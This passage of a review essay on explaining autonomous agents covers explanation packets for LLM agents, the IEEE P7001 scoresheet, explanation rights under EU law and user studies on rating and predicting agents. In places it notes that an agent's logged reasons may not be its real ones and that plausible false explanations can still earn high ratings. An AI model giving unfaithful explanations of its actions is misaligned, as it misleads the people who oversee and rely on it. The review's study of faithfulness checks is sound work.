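The prototype covers the implementation and design levels. The domain level, which most members of a mixed society would need, exists only as a worked example, because somebody must first specify which events matter to users, perhaps from the written requirements. The quality of the explanations also depends on how a causal link is defined, which Yan and colleagues leave to whoever builds each level.

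The tool is also limited to explaining one agent at a time. In a short summary under the same title, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) list interactions between agents as future work. In the example, the robot can order more beer from a supermarket, which is another agent. If a delivery never came, the robot's log might show only that it had placed the order.

### Evidence that comes with the explanation

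The reasons in a language-model agent's log may not be the real ones, so whoever receives the explanation needs a way to check them. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "minimal explanation packet" that contains the explanation, the evidence behind it and the results of checks on its reliability.

For an agent that books flights, the explanation would be a trace that connects each reasoning step to an action. The evidence would include the customer's request, the agent's exchanges with the booking system, and any changes to the agent's plan or memory. Checks would include replaying the run to see whether the agent behaves consistently, and flagging places where it broke a rule, for example by losing track of which flight it had already cancelled.

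Chaduvula and colleagues tried out the flags on an agent's logs from 50 airline customer-service tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, marked the rules broken in each log without being given the task outcomes. The agent succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the runs in which it lost track of the state of the task, and in 73.5 per cent of the others. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because these percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, whereas the article's table of results gives 28 and 22.

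The result suggests that such flags can point to what went wrong, although losing track may not have caused all of those failures. No people took part, so the experiment does not show whether the packet would help a customer. It also covered only single agents. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues that shares several authors with the experiment, presents the packet as a standard record for agents in general and reports major gaps in methods for attributing results in multi-agent systems.

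### From requirements to a checklist

A buyer or inspector needs requirements that can be checked against an actual product. One attempt is IEEE P7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE. It distinguishes five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale. According to the summary by Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, the scale for end users runs as follows:

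- 0: no transparency;
- 1: general information about how the system works;
- 2: the same information in interactive form;
- 3: answers to "why?" questions about particular cases;
- 4: answers to "what if?" questions;
- 5: continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation.

Winikoff and colleagues find that this covers explanation in too little detail, and their own one-page scoresheet covers it in more. The scoresheet, which has no total score, records whether the source code, training data, developers and trusted experts are available, how reliable the explanations are, and whether users can find out how the system works and how well it performs. It also records which concepts the explanations use, such as beliefs, goals and preferences, which questions the system can answer, and whether the system generates the answers automatically.

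Several of the requirements discussed above correspond to items on the sheet. An assessor of the teachers' timetable program might use them like this:

| Requirement | Item on the scoresheet | What the assessor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is truthful | Reliability, low or high, and the steps taken to ensure it | Answers that come from the limits the scheduler actually used |
| It addresses the foil | "Why not?" and contrastive questions | An answer to "Why do I start at 8 and not at 10?" |
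| It tells people what they could change | "How to be?" questions, about which inputs would produce a given result | An answer to "What would let me finish at 3?" |
| It suits the explainee | Explanations that users can customise or explore interactively | A short answer for Alice and a full one for the head teacher |

The reliability item is the most demanding. Winikoff and colleagues have most confidence in explanations that come directly from the decision-making module or its log. If a system instead uses a separate model to produce explanations, the assessor should want evidence that this model agrees with the decision-making module, for example from reruns in which the developers altered a supposed reason, as an investigator could do for the lane change.

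Customised explanations matter because people move between roles. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own. For example, the head teacher who uses the timetable program may also teach classes that it schedules.

The scoresheet mostly records which kinds of explanation a system offers, so a system can get a tick for "why?" even if nobody understands its answers. It has a box for preferences, but none for whether the explanation covers *other people's* preferences, protects their privacy or describes the joint result of several agents. An assessor could add these under "other", but for mixed societies they would deserve their own boxes.

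### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has two articles on explanation, each for a different audience. Article 13 is for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. The provider, usually the developer, must make such a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and must supply instructions covering its capabilities, limitations and foreseeable risks.

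Article 86 lets affected people demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

An amendment to the EU AI Act has changed the starting dates for its high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review names employment and credit assessment among those uses. For AI built into regulated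 products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 86 is in a different chapter and so appears to have kept its original date, 2 August 2026. But the right exists only if the system counts as high-risk, and the rules that decide this have been postponed. In practice, people may be unable to rely on the right before December 2027.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. The most important ruling on what it requires is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the rating, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court saw this as a clear sign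 that the information was factually wrong, and asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to.

The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data, which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so the company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

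If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This could resolve Bob's difficulty with the timetable, because an authority could check that Alice's limits forced the result without necessarily telling Bob what they were.

It is less clear that Bob would have a right to an explanation at all. The GDPR provision covers decisions made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects, so it probably does not apply if the head teacher seriously reviews each timetable. Article 86 can cover decisions that a person makes with a system's help, but only if the system counts as high-risk, and not every scheduling program will.

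Neither law seems to give anyone a right to an explanation of an outcome that several independent agents produced together, because both apply to decisions about a person. When a thousand trading programs together make a price collapse, or separately owned cars form a queue, there may be no such decision to explain. Article 86 also expressly excludes the Annex III systems for critical infrastructure, which include safety components used in managing road traffic.

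The AI Act deals with interaction in one indirect way. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems. Under Article 13, the instructions must warn deployers, the organisations that use the system, of risks that such misuse may create. This warning is given in advance and does not explain afterwards what several agents did.

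*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that when harm arises even though every component followed its own rules, nobody can assign responsibility because no party produces the necessary records. These records would have to measure how much each component and its owner contributed, rest on verified logs of what happened and what each party knew, and be produced continuously so that somebody could step in before the harm was complete. No company is likely to have all of this information about its competitors' agents. A regulator that wanted outcome explanations would probably have to require the records in advance.

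### When everyone hears the explanation

Privacy and trade secrets are familiar reasons for limiting what an explanation reveals. In a multi-agent system, another reason is that people and agents act on what they learn. Woodgate and colleagues cite work by Arnott and colleagues on queuing cars, in which telling every driver about an extra road can make them all arrive later.

Braess's paradox is a standard example of how this happens. Each morning, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. Each route has a motorway, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes travelling.

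Now suppose we add a link that takes no time to drive, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. A driver who uses it can take both narrow roads and avoid the motorways. Once the 4,000 self-interested drivers learn of the link, they all do this, and each narrow road takes 4,000/100 = 40 minutes. Everyone now needs 80 minutes instead of 65. No driver can gain by going back to an old route, because one narrow road and one motorway would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

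Suppose a navigation agent recommends the link and explains that it is faster than the motorway. The explanation is true and improves the driver's predictions, so it passes Woodgate and colleagues' test for a useful explanation. Yet when every driver receives it, they all lose 15 minutes. The test cannot detect this because it evaluates an explanation for one explainee at a time.

Telling only some of the drivers changes the result. If the rest continue to split evenly between the two old routes, the journey times in minutes are as follows:

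| Drivers who know of the link | Their journey | Everyone else's journey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

With 500 informed drivers, the average falls slightly, but only because those drivers save 20 minutes while everyone else loses two and a half. But Woodgate and colleagues report that, in the work on queuing cars, informing a privileged group can leave everyone better off, though some more than others. Whether secrecy helps the uninformed drivers therefore depends on the road network, and those drivers cannot check whether it does.

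The harm also depends on the drivers' self-interest. If they all accepted routes from a central program, it could tell them about the link and explain that they would all be later if everyone used it. But a driver who took the link while the others avoided it would get to the city in 40 minutes instead of 65, so an explanation alone would not keep people off it. The road authority would have to charge for the link or close it. To see why, the authority would have to know about all 4,000 journeys, even if each driver heard only about their own.

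## Studies of how people explain agents and which explanations they prefer

De Graaf and Malle argued that people would expect artificial agents to explain themselves as people do, by giving reasons. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues asked whether people mention a self-driving car's purposes when they explain what it did, and whether other people like such explanations.

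First, 54 people watched short animated videos of traffic from above and explained in their own words what a blue car was doing. There were 14 scenarios, and each person saw seven. In one, the blue car overtakes a vehicle that is slowing down for a T-junction, much as vehicle 0 did in the lane change. The instructions gave the blue car's destination. For half of the writers they called it a self-driving car, and for the other half just a car. Each writer answered four prompts about each video:

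- describe the car's actions;
- explain why it took these actions over different ones to reach its goal;
- explain how the scenario influenced it to take them;
- describe changes to the scenario that would make it act differently.

Some answers mentioned purposes even though the first prompt asked only for a description. Of the 361 answers to that prompt, 138 (38 per cent) contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let". The researchers counted these with a keyword search and did not code the answers by hand. Such a search misses purposes that are worded differently and may count those of someone other than the agent being described, as in "the pedestrians waited to cross".

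Next, 382 other people rated the answers to the remaining three prompts. They judged how much each answer dealt with the car's goals, other road users' actions, and the road layout or traffic laws, and whether it was contrastive. By their ratings, 73 per cent of the answers combined at least two of these elements. People who explain a car's behaviour in their own words often mix kinds of explanation, even when a prompt asks for only one.

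### Which explanations of the car did people like?

The raters also scored each answer for how satisfying, complete and detailed it was, and Gyevnar and colleagues averaged these scores into one measure of quality. Answers about the car's purpose and answers about what influenced it both scored slightly higher than answers about what would have changed its behaviour (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). Scores for answers to the same prompt could differ far more. In a scenario with a pedestrian crossing, an answer saying that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06.

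For every prompt, the best predictor of an answer's quality was how much the raters thought it dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. But the raters, unlike the writers, did not know where the car was going, so they may have liked answers that mentioned the goal partly because they learned something new from them. A passenger who chose the destination might value such answers less.

Gyevnar and colleagues call the answers about influences "mechanistic", but their examples mention pedestrians, a sharp corner and road markings, not the car's software. The good ratings for these answers therefore do not suggest that a passenger would like hearing about branches and scores in a tree search.

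The low ratings for counterfactuals may be partly due to the prompt, which asked writers to change the scenario, not to explain what had happened. The study cites an experiment by Celar and Byrne with the opposite result. Their participants saw an algorithm decide whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit, and they preferred "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" to a statement that drinking 5 units had put the person above it. Because there is a single threshold, a driver learns nearly everything there is to know from that counterfactual. Many different changes could alter what a car does in traffic, so a reader learns much less from a counterfactual about one of them.

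Calling the car self-driving did not detectably change how much purpose raters found in the answers or how good they thought the answers were. This supports the first half of de Graaf and Malle's argument, that people treat artificial agents as having purposes, or at least talk as if they do. The result is weaker evidence about which explanations people want, because the rating questions always called the car self-driving, so nobody rated an explanation believing that a human was driving.

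### What a satisfaction scale asks

Many rating studies of explanations take their questions from scales by Hoffman and colleagues. Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, adapted them for a simulation of delivery drones. Participants answered most questions on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some questions were about whether the explanation was satisfying, had enough detail, and helped the participant understand how the simulation works. Others were about trust in the simulation: whether participants were confident in it or wary of it, whether its outputs were predictable, whether it worked quickly, and whether they could count on it "to be correct all the time".

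Nobody should agree with that last statement if the agent makes mistakes. A high trust score is desirable only if the agent deserves it, and the scale does not compare people's trust with the agent's performance. It therefore does not measure calibrated trust, which depends on when people trust the agent. Gyevnar and colleagues came closer to measuring this by asking whether an explanation helped people judge when to trust the car and when not to. Responses to this item hardly differed between their three prompts. The answers are also only opinions, since people can believe they can spot a car's mistakes when they cannot.

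Small changes in wording also matter. Most of Mualla and colleagues' questionnaire items were about "the simulation tool" rather than any drone's decision. A participant who liked the clear map might have given high ratings without knowing why a drone had turned back.

### The bus ticket

In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) studied which of Malle's three kinds of reason (beliefs, desires and valuings) people want to hear from an agent. They asked participants to imagine SAM, a phone assistant that acts on its own initiative. SAM knows that its owner goes home on foot, by bicycle or by bus. One day it buys a bus ticket without asking, which surprises the owner, who usually walks or cycles.

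SAM's full explanation has four kinds of element. The first is beliefs, that no bicycle was available and that there was money for a ticket. The second is a valuing, that the bus is quicker than walking, and SAM believes speed matters most to the owner. The third is the desire to let the owner catch the bus. The fourth links one action to a later one by stating that SAM had to buy the ticket so that the owner could take the bus. Participants saw five versions in random order, rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each was, and ranked them.

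| Version | Beliefs | Valuing | Desire | Link | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| E2 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Top |
| E3 | – | Yes | – | – | Middle |
| E4 | Yes | – | – | – | Bottom |
| E5 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Bottom |

Winikoff and Sidorenko analysed each ranking as a series of choices, first from all five versions, then from the remaining four, and so on. Including the valuing multiplied a version's odds of being chosen by about 11. Including beliefs multiplied them by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while including the link cut them to about a third. The effect of the link is hard to interpret because only E1 had one, and E1 was also the longest version.

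The scenario may explain much of this pattern. The owner is surprised that SAM chose the bus over walking, and only the valuing explains why the bus was better. The desire to let the owner catch the bus is already obvious from the ticket. In other situations, such as when a robot leaves a room for no visible reason, the desire could be the most useful part of the explanation. The valuing also shows the owner what SAM assumed about their priorities. An owner who cares more about exercise than speed could correct that assumption, which matters for any agent that acts on somebody's behalf.

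Some earlier researchers limited explanations to a single belief or desire to keep them short. The highest-ranked explanation, E2, was longer than both E3 and E4, which is evidence against this limit.

### Shorter explanations through the foil

In his 2026 study, Winikoff looked for a better way to shorten explanations. Using the foil as a filter cut the coffee agent's answer about its staff card from six items to two. His method also drops the conditions for the agent's earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about one action found the earlier ones unsurprising. If the person has not named a foil, the method checks every valid foil and keeps any reason relevant to at least one.

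To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, he generated 1,000 random agent programs in tree form, each with at least 20 nodes, and compared full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. As full explanations grew beyond about ten items, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant. The method should therefore suit large programs, whose full explanations would be too long for most readers.

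He then tested it on 104 people, after excluding 30 of the 161 responses for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust. They read about two agents, a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions side by side.

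People preferred the contrastive explanation in the first two pancake scenarios. When the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, for instance, "I do not have a mixer" was enough, and the full explanation added only that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes. People preferred the full explanation in the third and fourth scenarios, and had no significant preference in the last two.

The third and fourth scenarios show how a contrastive explanation can go wrong. In the third, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation is that it has a spatula. The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, which may not have occurred to the readers. Winikoff notes that the filter had removed the fact that the first side was ready, which would answer someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake *now*. In the fourth scenario, the drone has accepted a request to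 guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation says it did this instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. Most readers were probably wondering why it was not guiding the rescuer, and only the full explanation mentions the low battery. Readers in the survey did not choose the foil in either case, and Winikoff recommends letting users name it themselves.

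Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with about 3 for both agents in the group given full explanations. Contrastive explanations made people more confident that the agent had acted correctly in only two of the six scenarios, and made them feel they understood it better in only one. With six tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about a quarter if the tests are independent, so the single result on understanding (*p* = 0.041) could easily be a false positive.

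### More confident without an explanation

After each scenario, participants said whether they believed the agent had done what it should. Surprisingly, in the third and fourth scenarios, people who received no explanation were significantly more confident of this than people who received a full one. Confidence did not differ significantly between people who received no explanation and those who received a contrastive one.

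Winikoff also concludes that full explanations reduced *trust* compared with no explanation, but his own test showed no significant difference. Even the result on confidence is somewhat fragile, because he adjusted it for comparing three groups but apparently not for testing six scenarios. However, he cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made users of a health application for children with diabetes less likely to follow its recommendations.

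An explanation could lower confidence in several ways. He suggests that a long or complex one may put people off. The full explanations are also clumsy. For the spatula, the robot says that it wants to cook pancakes and that it wants to make pancakes. Even though every item is true, a reader might reasonably wonder whether such a robot knows what it is doing.

An explanation may also draw attention to something questionable. According to the full explanation, the drone has received no new requests, although it has just accepted one and is flying somewhere else. A reader who had assumed the drone was acting correctly might start to doubt it, which would be useful if the drone had abandoned a rescuer for no good reason.

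Whether lower confidence is a drawback of an explanation therefore depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose people without explanations approve 90 per cent of both an agent's right actions and its wrong ones. With explanations, they approve 80 per cent of its right actions but only 30 per cent of its wrong ones. The following table uses these invented figures to show how often people would judge an action correctly.

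| How often the agent acts correctly | Correct judgements without explanations | Correct judgements with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 79% |
| 80% | 74% | 78% |
| 60% | 58% | 76% |

Explanations make people less confident in every row, but they help people judge the two less reliable agents. They make judgements worse for the agents that are nearly always right, although they could still be worth having if missing a single mistake would have serious consequences. Winikoff treats both his agents as trustworthy, and none of his scenarios includes an obvious mistake, so his study corresponds to the top row, where any loss of confidence is a loss of accuracy. His result is a good reason not to give people a long list of obvious reasons for a sensible action, but it cannot show whether the same list would have helped them notice a mistake, such as flipping a raw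 pancake.

### Messages from ten drones

A person who supervises several agents may receive more explanations than they can read, even if each one is short. Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues studied this problem in *Human-agent Explainability*, using simulated drones that deliver packages. The drones decide among themselves which one takes each package, and report what they are doing and any problems, such as damaged packages. An assistant program passes their reports to a human operator and can filter out messages that the drones have marked as low priority.

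In this first experiment, 27 students watched the same simulation. Eleven saw no explanations, eight saw all of them and eight saw a filtered selection. The 16 who saw explanations rated their understanding at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who saw none.

The evidence for filtering was weaker. In the last part of the simulation, with ten drones, people who saw every message were more likely to say that there was too much detail. But they were also more likely to say that watching once had been enough to understand the simulation (a median of 4 compared with 3), although this difference narrowly missed significance. The data show only that people complain less about the amount of detail when messages are filtered, although Mualla and colleagues conclude that filtering increases understanding when there are too many details.

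The second experiment had 90 volunteers in three groups of 30. One group saw messages through the same kind of fixed filter. Another had an adaptive filter, which cuts or simplifies messages only when there are too many. The third had the adaptive filter and also received contrastive explanations when something unexpected happened. For example, a drone might send a message that it was now heading for package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone had already delivered package 1. The message explains only one drone's change of course, but the operator needs to know about the other drone to understand it.

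| | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter and contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "From the explanation, I understand better how the simulation tool works" (1–5) | 2.83 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| Last part has sufficient detail (1–5) | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.57 |
| Ten drones were not overwhelming (1–5) | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 |
| Estimated deliveries (true number: 30) | 15.0 | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| Estimated problems (true number: 12) | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

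The third group did significantly better than the first on all the questions about understanding, detail and feeling overwhelmed. It did not differ significantly from the second group on any of these questions, so the experiment does not show that adding contrastive explanations to the adaptive filter helped. Trust did not differ reliably between any of the groups. Mualla and colleagues speculate that trust takes more than a single session to develop.

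The last two rows of the table are the most informative because they cover what participants could get wrong. Even the best group, which rated its understanding above 4 out of 5, noticed on average only about two thirds of the problems. Mualla and colleagues infer that people overestimated their understanding, which may be too harsh, since someone can understand why each drone turned back without keeping count. But an operator who misses a third of the problems, or nearly three quarters with the fixed filter, would struggle to supervise the drones, and the satisfaction items would not reveal this.

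### What a dozen people can tell a designer

Some rating studies are much smaller than this. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, July 2026) presents a program that schedules hospital nurses and explains its decisions. Merhout and Inclezan used a survey to collect people's feedback on the explanations. The scheduler receives penalty points for breaking rules. An understaffed shift adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. To explain a decision, the program works out what would have happened under a different decision and looks for undesirable results. For example, a nurse called Zelda prefers day shifts. If somebody asks why she is on the day shift, the program can answer that any other shift would have gone against her preference.

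Designers who show explanations like this to 12 people will very probably discover any serious problem with the wording. If a sentence confuses a third of all readers, the chance that it confuses at least one of the 12 is over 99 per cent.

But 12 people are far too few to estimate what share of readers will understand an explanation. If nine of them understood it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all similar readers would run from about 43 to 95 per cent. Even if all 12 understood it, the interval would allow for up to about a quarter of similar readers not understanding it. Designers would need many more participants to find out whether one version is better than another, unless the difference were very large.

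A larger sample would not solve every problem. Somebody who has never worked on a ward can say whether a sentence is clear, but they have no shift of their own to be unhappy about, and so no real foil. They also cannot tell whether the explanation is complete. Another nurse, Howard, has no recorded preferences and works a night shift on 2 February. If the scheduler could have given that shift to somebody else without any penalty, the truthful answer is that nothing in its rules favoured giving it to Howard. He would probably find this unsatisfying, and a poor rating from him would be a fair criticism of the scheduler even though the explanation was accurate.

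### Good ratings for wrong explanations

People are the best judges of some aspects of an explanation, such as whether it answered the question they had in mind. Inspecting the pancake robot's program would not have revealed that readers did not care about throwing the pancake. Ratings also show whether people are willing to read an explanation, which matters if they are free to ignore it.

But ratings depend partly on the person giving them. In both studies that Winikoff worked on, people who trusted technology in general also tended to trust the specific agent more, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.52. Ratings also depend on how an explanation is written. Gyevnar and colleagues found that longer explanations of the car's behaviour scored higher. The longer explanations may also have had more content, since explanations that mentioned more causes scored higher too. Still, a fluent writer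 or a language model can easily add both words and causes without knowing why the car behaved as it did.

A more serious problem is that people can mark an explanation down for being false only if they can tell that it is. In the scenario with the pedestrian crossing, the designers had the car slow down before a right turn because a building blocked its view. One writer explained that the car had to slow down because the turn was a right angle, and that it then stopped for the pedestrians. Raters gave this explanation 4.78 out of 5. A sharp corner is a sensible reason to slow down, but it was not the designers' reason, and a person who believed it would mispredict how fast the car would take the same corner if the building were gone.

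Something similar seems to have happened in Winikoff's last two scenarios. The drone's job there is to deliver supplies to a rescuer, but its full explanation says that its task is to *guide* the rescuer. Perhaps the program used one name for both jobs, but to a reader, only the full explanation, not the contrastive one, stated the wrong task. People did not rate the quality of the two explanations significantly differently, and they had no significant preference when they saw them side by side. Groups of about 35 could have been too small to reveal a modest difference, but a plain error about what the drone was doing ought to have had a larger effect.

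Neither study set out to test whether people can recognise a false explanation. A researcher could test this with an agent whose reasons are recorded, such as a BDI agent, by giving some raters its real reason and others a plausible invented one. If both received the same ratings, a company could get high ratings for its cars' explanations without basing them on the cars' logs.

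## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict agents

People can rate a false explanation highly because they have no way to check it. A prediction test gets round this, because the agent's own behaviour decides which answers are right. The basic version has four steps:

1. People watch the agent act in several situations.
2. The researcher explains the agent's actions to one group, chosen at random, and gives the other group no explanations.
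3. Everyone sees a new situation, stopped just before the agent acts, and picks its next action or its goal from a list.
4. The researcher scores each answer against what the agent does next, or against the goal its designers gave it.

Some researchers remove the explanations before asking questions, so people have to rely on what they have learned about the agent. Others leave an explanation on the screen. In that case, a high score may mean only that people could read the explanation, although that is still useful to know if operators will have it in front of them at work.

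### Prediction gain

Prediction gain is the percentage of people's predictions that are correct with an explanation minus the percentage that are correct without one. In an invented example, people watch a driverless car and then predict whether it will stay in its lane, change lanes or stop at new junctions.

| Group | Correct predictions (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 44% |
| Empty explanation | 57% |
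| Real explanation | 62% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent. The prediction gain is 62 − 44 = 18 points. An empty explanation, such as "The car moved left because that was the manoeuvre it selected", looks like a real one but contains no reason. It might help by making people study the clip longer, or by pointing out which action mattered. Here it accounts for 13 of the 18 points, so 5 come from the content of the real explanation. A company that didn't test an empty explanation would credit the content of its explanations with all 18 points, more than three times what it contributed.

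A five-point difference is also hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a researcher would need about 1,500 answers in each group, or nearly 190 people answering eight questions each. All the experiments described below are smaller.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend that every study include a group without explanations, to show whether people are guessing or biased towards certain answers. They suggest that this group could sometimes receive a plain description of the agent's next action, which would work much like an empty explanation.

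### Causal explanations of a StarCraft II agent

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a simplified version, with four actions, of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. They drew a graph of what influences what in the game, and a program learned the strength of each influence while the agent trained. To explain an action, the program follows the graph from that action to the agent's rewards. For example, if someone asks why the agent did not build barracks, the answer is that supply depots were more desirable, because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

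The experiment had 120 participants in four equal groups. One group received these causal explanations, and another received a more detailed version. A third was told only that an action was likely to increase some relevant quantity, and the last received no explanation. After watching five clips of the game, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8 out of 16. The percentages below come from a second analysis by Madumal and colleagues, which counted "I don't know" as wrong.

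| Explanation | Score out of 16 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant quantity | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

The causal explanations therefore improved people's predictions by about 15 points. Most of this gain probably came from the explanations' content. The experiment had no empty explanation for comparison, but the statements about a relevant quantity are a rough substitute because they also gave people a sentence and a diagram to study. Those statements improved predictions by only 3 points, significantly less than the causal explanations did.

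In half of the new clips, people could work out the agent's behaviour only by combining several explanations, and they did slightly worse on these. The program's causal model predicted the agent's actions with 91 to 95 per cent accuracy, so people seem to have learned only part of what it contained.

### More explanation, more mistakes

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied 124 people with no training in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent repeatedly chose which of four objects to attack. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's calculations. Another saw reward bars, which show the agent's estimate of the future score from each choice, broken down into types such as damage to enemy forts. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14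 decisions, people predicted the agent's choice before seeing it or its explanation, so only explanations of earlier decisions could help them.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. However, no group's predictions improved over the session, and the group with the most accurate predictions varied from one decision to the next.

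At three of the decisions, people who had seen both kinds of explanation were the least accurate, and people who had seen neither were the most accurate. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both kinds tried to weigh the agent's own health, which objects were friends and which enemies were strong, and chose the wrong target. The group with both kinds also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

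These results are less contradictory than they look, because someone can correctly say that the agent maximises its future score without being able to calculate which of four targets will lead to the highest score. A good description of an agent's goal helps people predict its behaviour only if they can also work out what that goal implies in the situation at hand.

### Predicting a team of robots

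When several agents cooperate, people must also know which of them a task requires. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested 116 people on simulated rescue robots. Rescuing a victim takes a flying robot and a ground robot. Boggess and colleagues adapted a method designed for single agents to explain when the flying robot performs a rescue. Its explanation mentioned an irrelevant fire and obstacle but omitted that a ground robot had to help. They added a filter that keeps only facts about the robots and conditions relevant to the task.

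People answered an average of 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the filtered explanations, compared with 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. They also did better with a chart of which robots did which tasks, and in what order, than with an animation of the robots at work (1.8 correct answers out of 2, compared with 0.9).

Every participant had an explanation when answering, so these results do not show how much explanations improved prediction. Of the three types of question in the published samples, two are yes-or-no and the third offers five actions and "I don't know". If all six questions followed this format, guessing would score about 2.3 on average, so the unfiltered explanations may not have helped at all. The sample questions also begin "Based on the explanation", and the explanation stays on the screen. The filtered explanations were clearly easier to apply, but the experiment does not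 show how much people learned about the robots.

The robots in this experiment followed a single joint policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) covers robots that each have their own policy and see only what is nearby, so the order of some tasks is uncertain. The new explanations distinguish what *must* happen before a task from what *may* need to happen. Boggess, Kraus and Feng compared them with explanations produced for each robot separately and then merged.

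Twenty-one people predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with the new explanations. In a separate experiment, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly using summaries of the whole team's behaviour, compared with 3.1 using a separate chart for each robot. The later work confirms that explaining how agents interact helps, but it again had no group that received no explanation.

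Separate charts can mislead even when each is accurate. Suppose two robots each start with the fire in 45 per cent of missions, more often than with any other task, but never both in the same mission. Charts of each robot's most likely plan would show both starting with the fire, which never happens.

### Guessing Ms. Pac-Man's goal

A test's results also depend on what it asks people to predict. Gyevnar and Towers compare four options:

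| What people predict | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next action | Easy to check | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term plans |
| Its overall goal | Easy to measure | Requires several agents trained for different goals |
| Its next sub-goal | Informative about long tasks | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| What change would make it act differently | Easy to check | The smallest such change can take a lot of computation to find |

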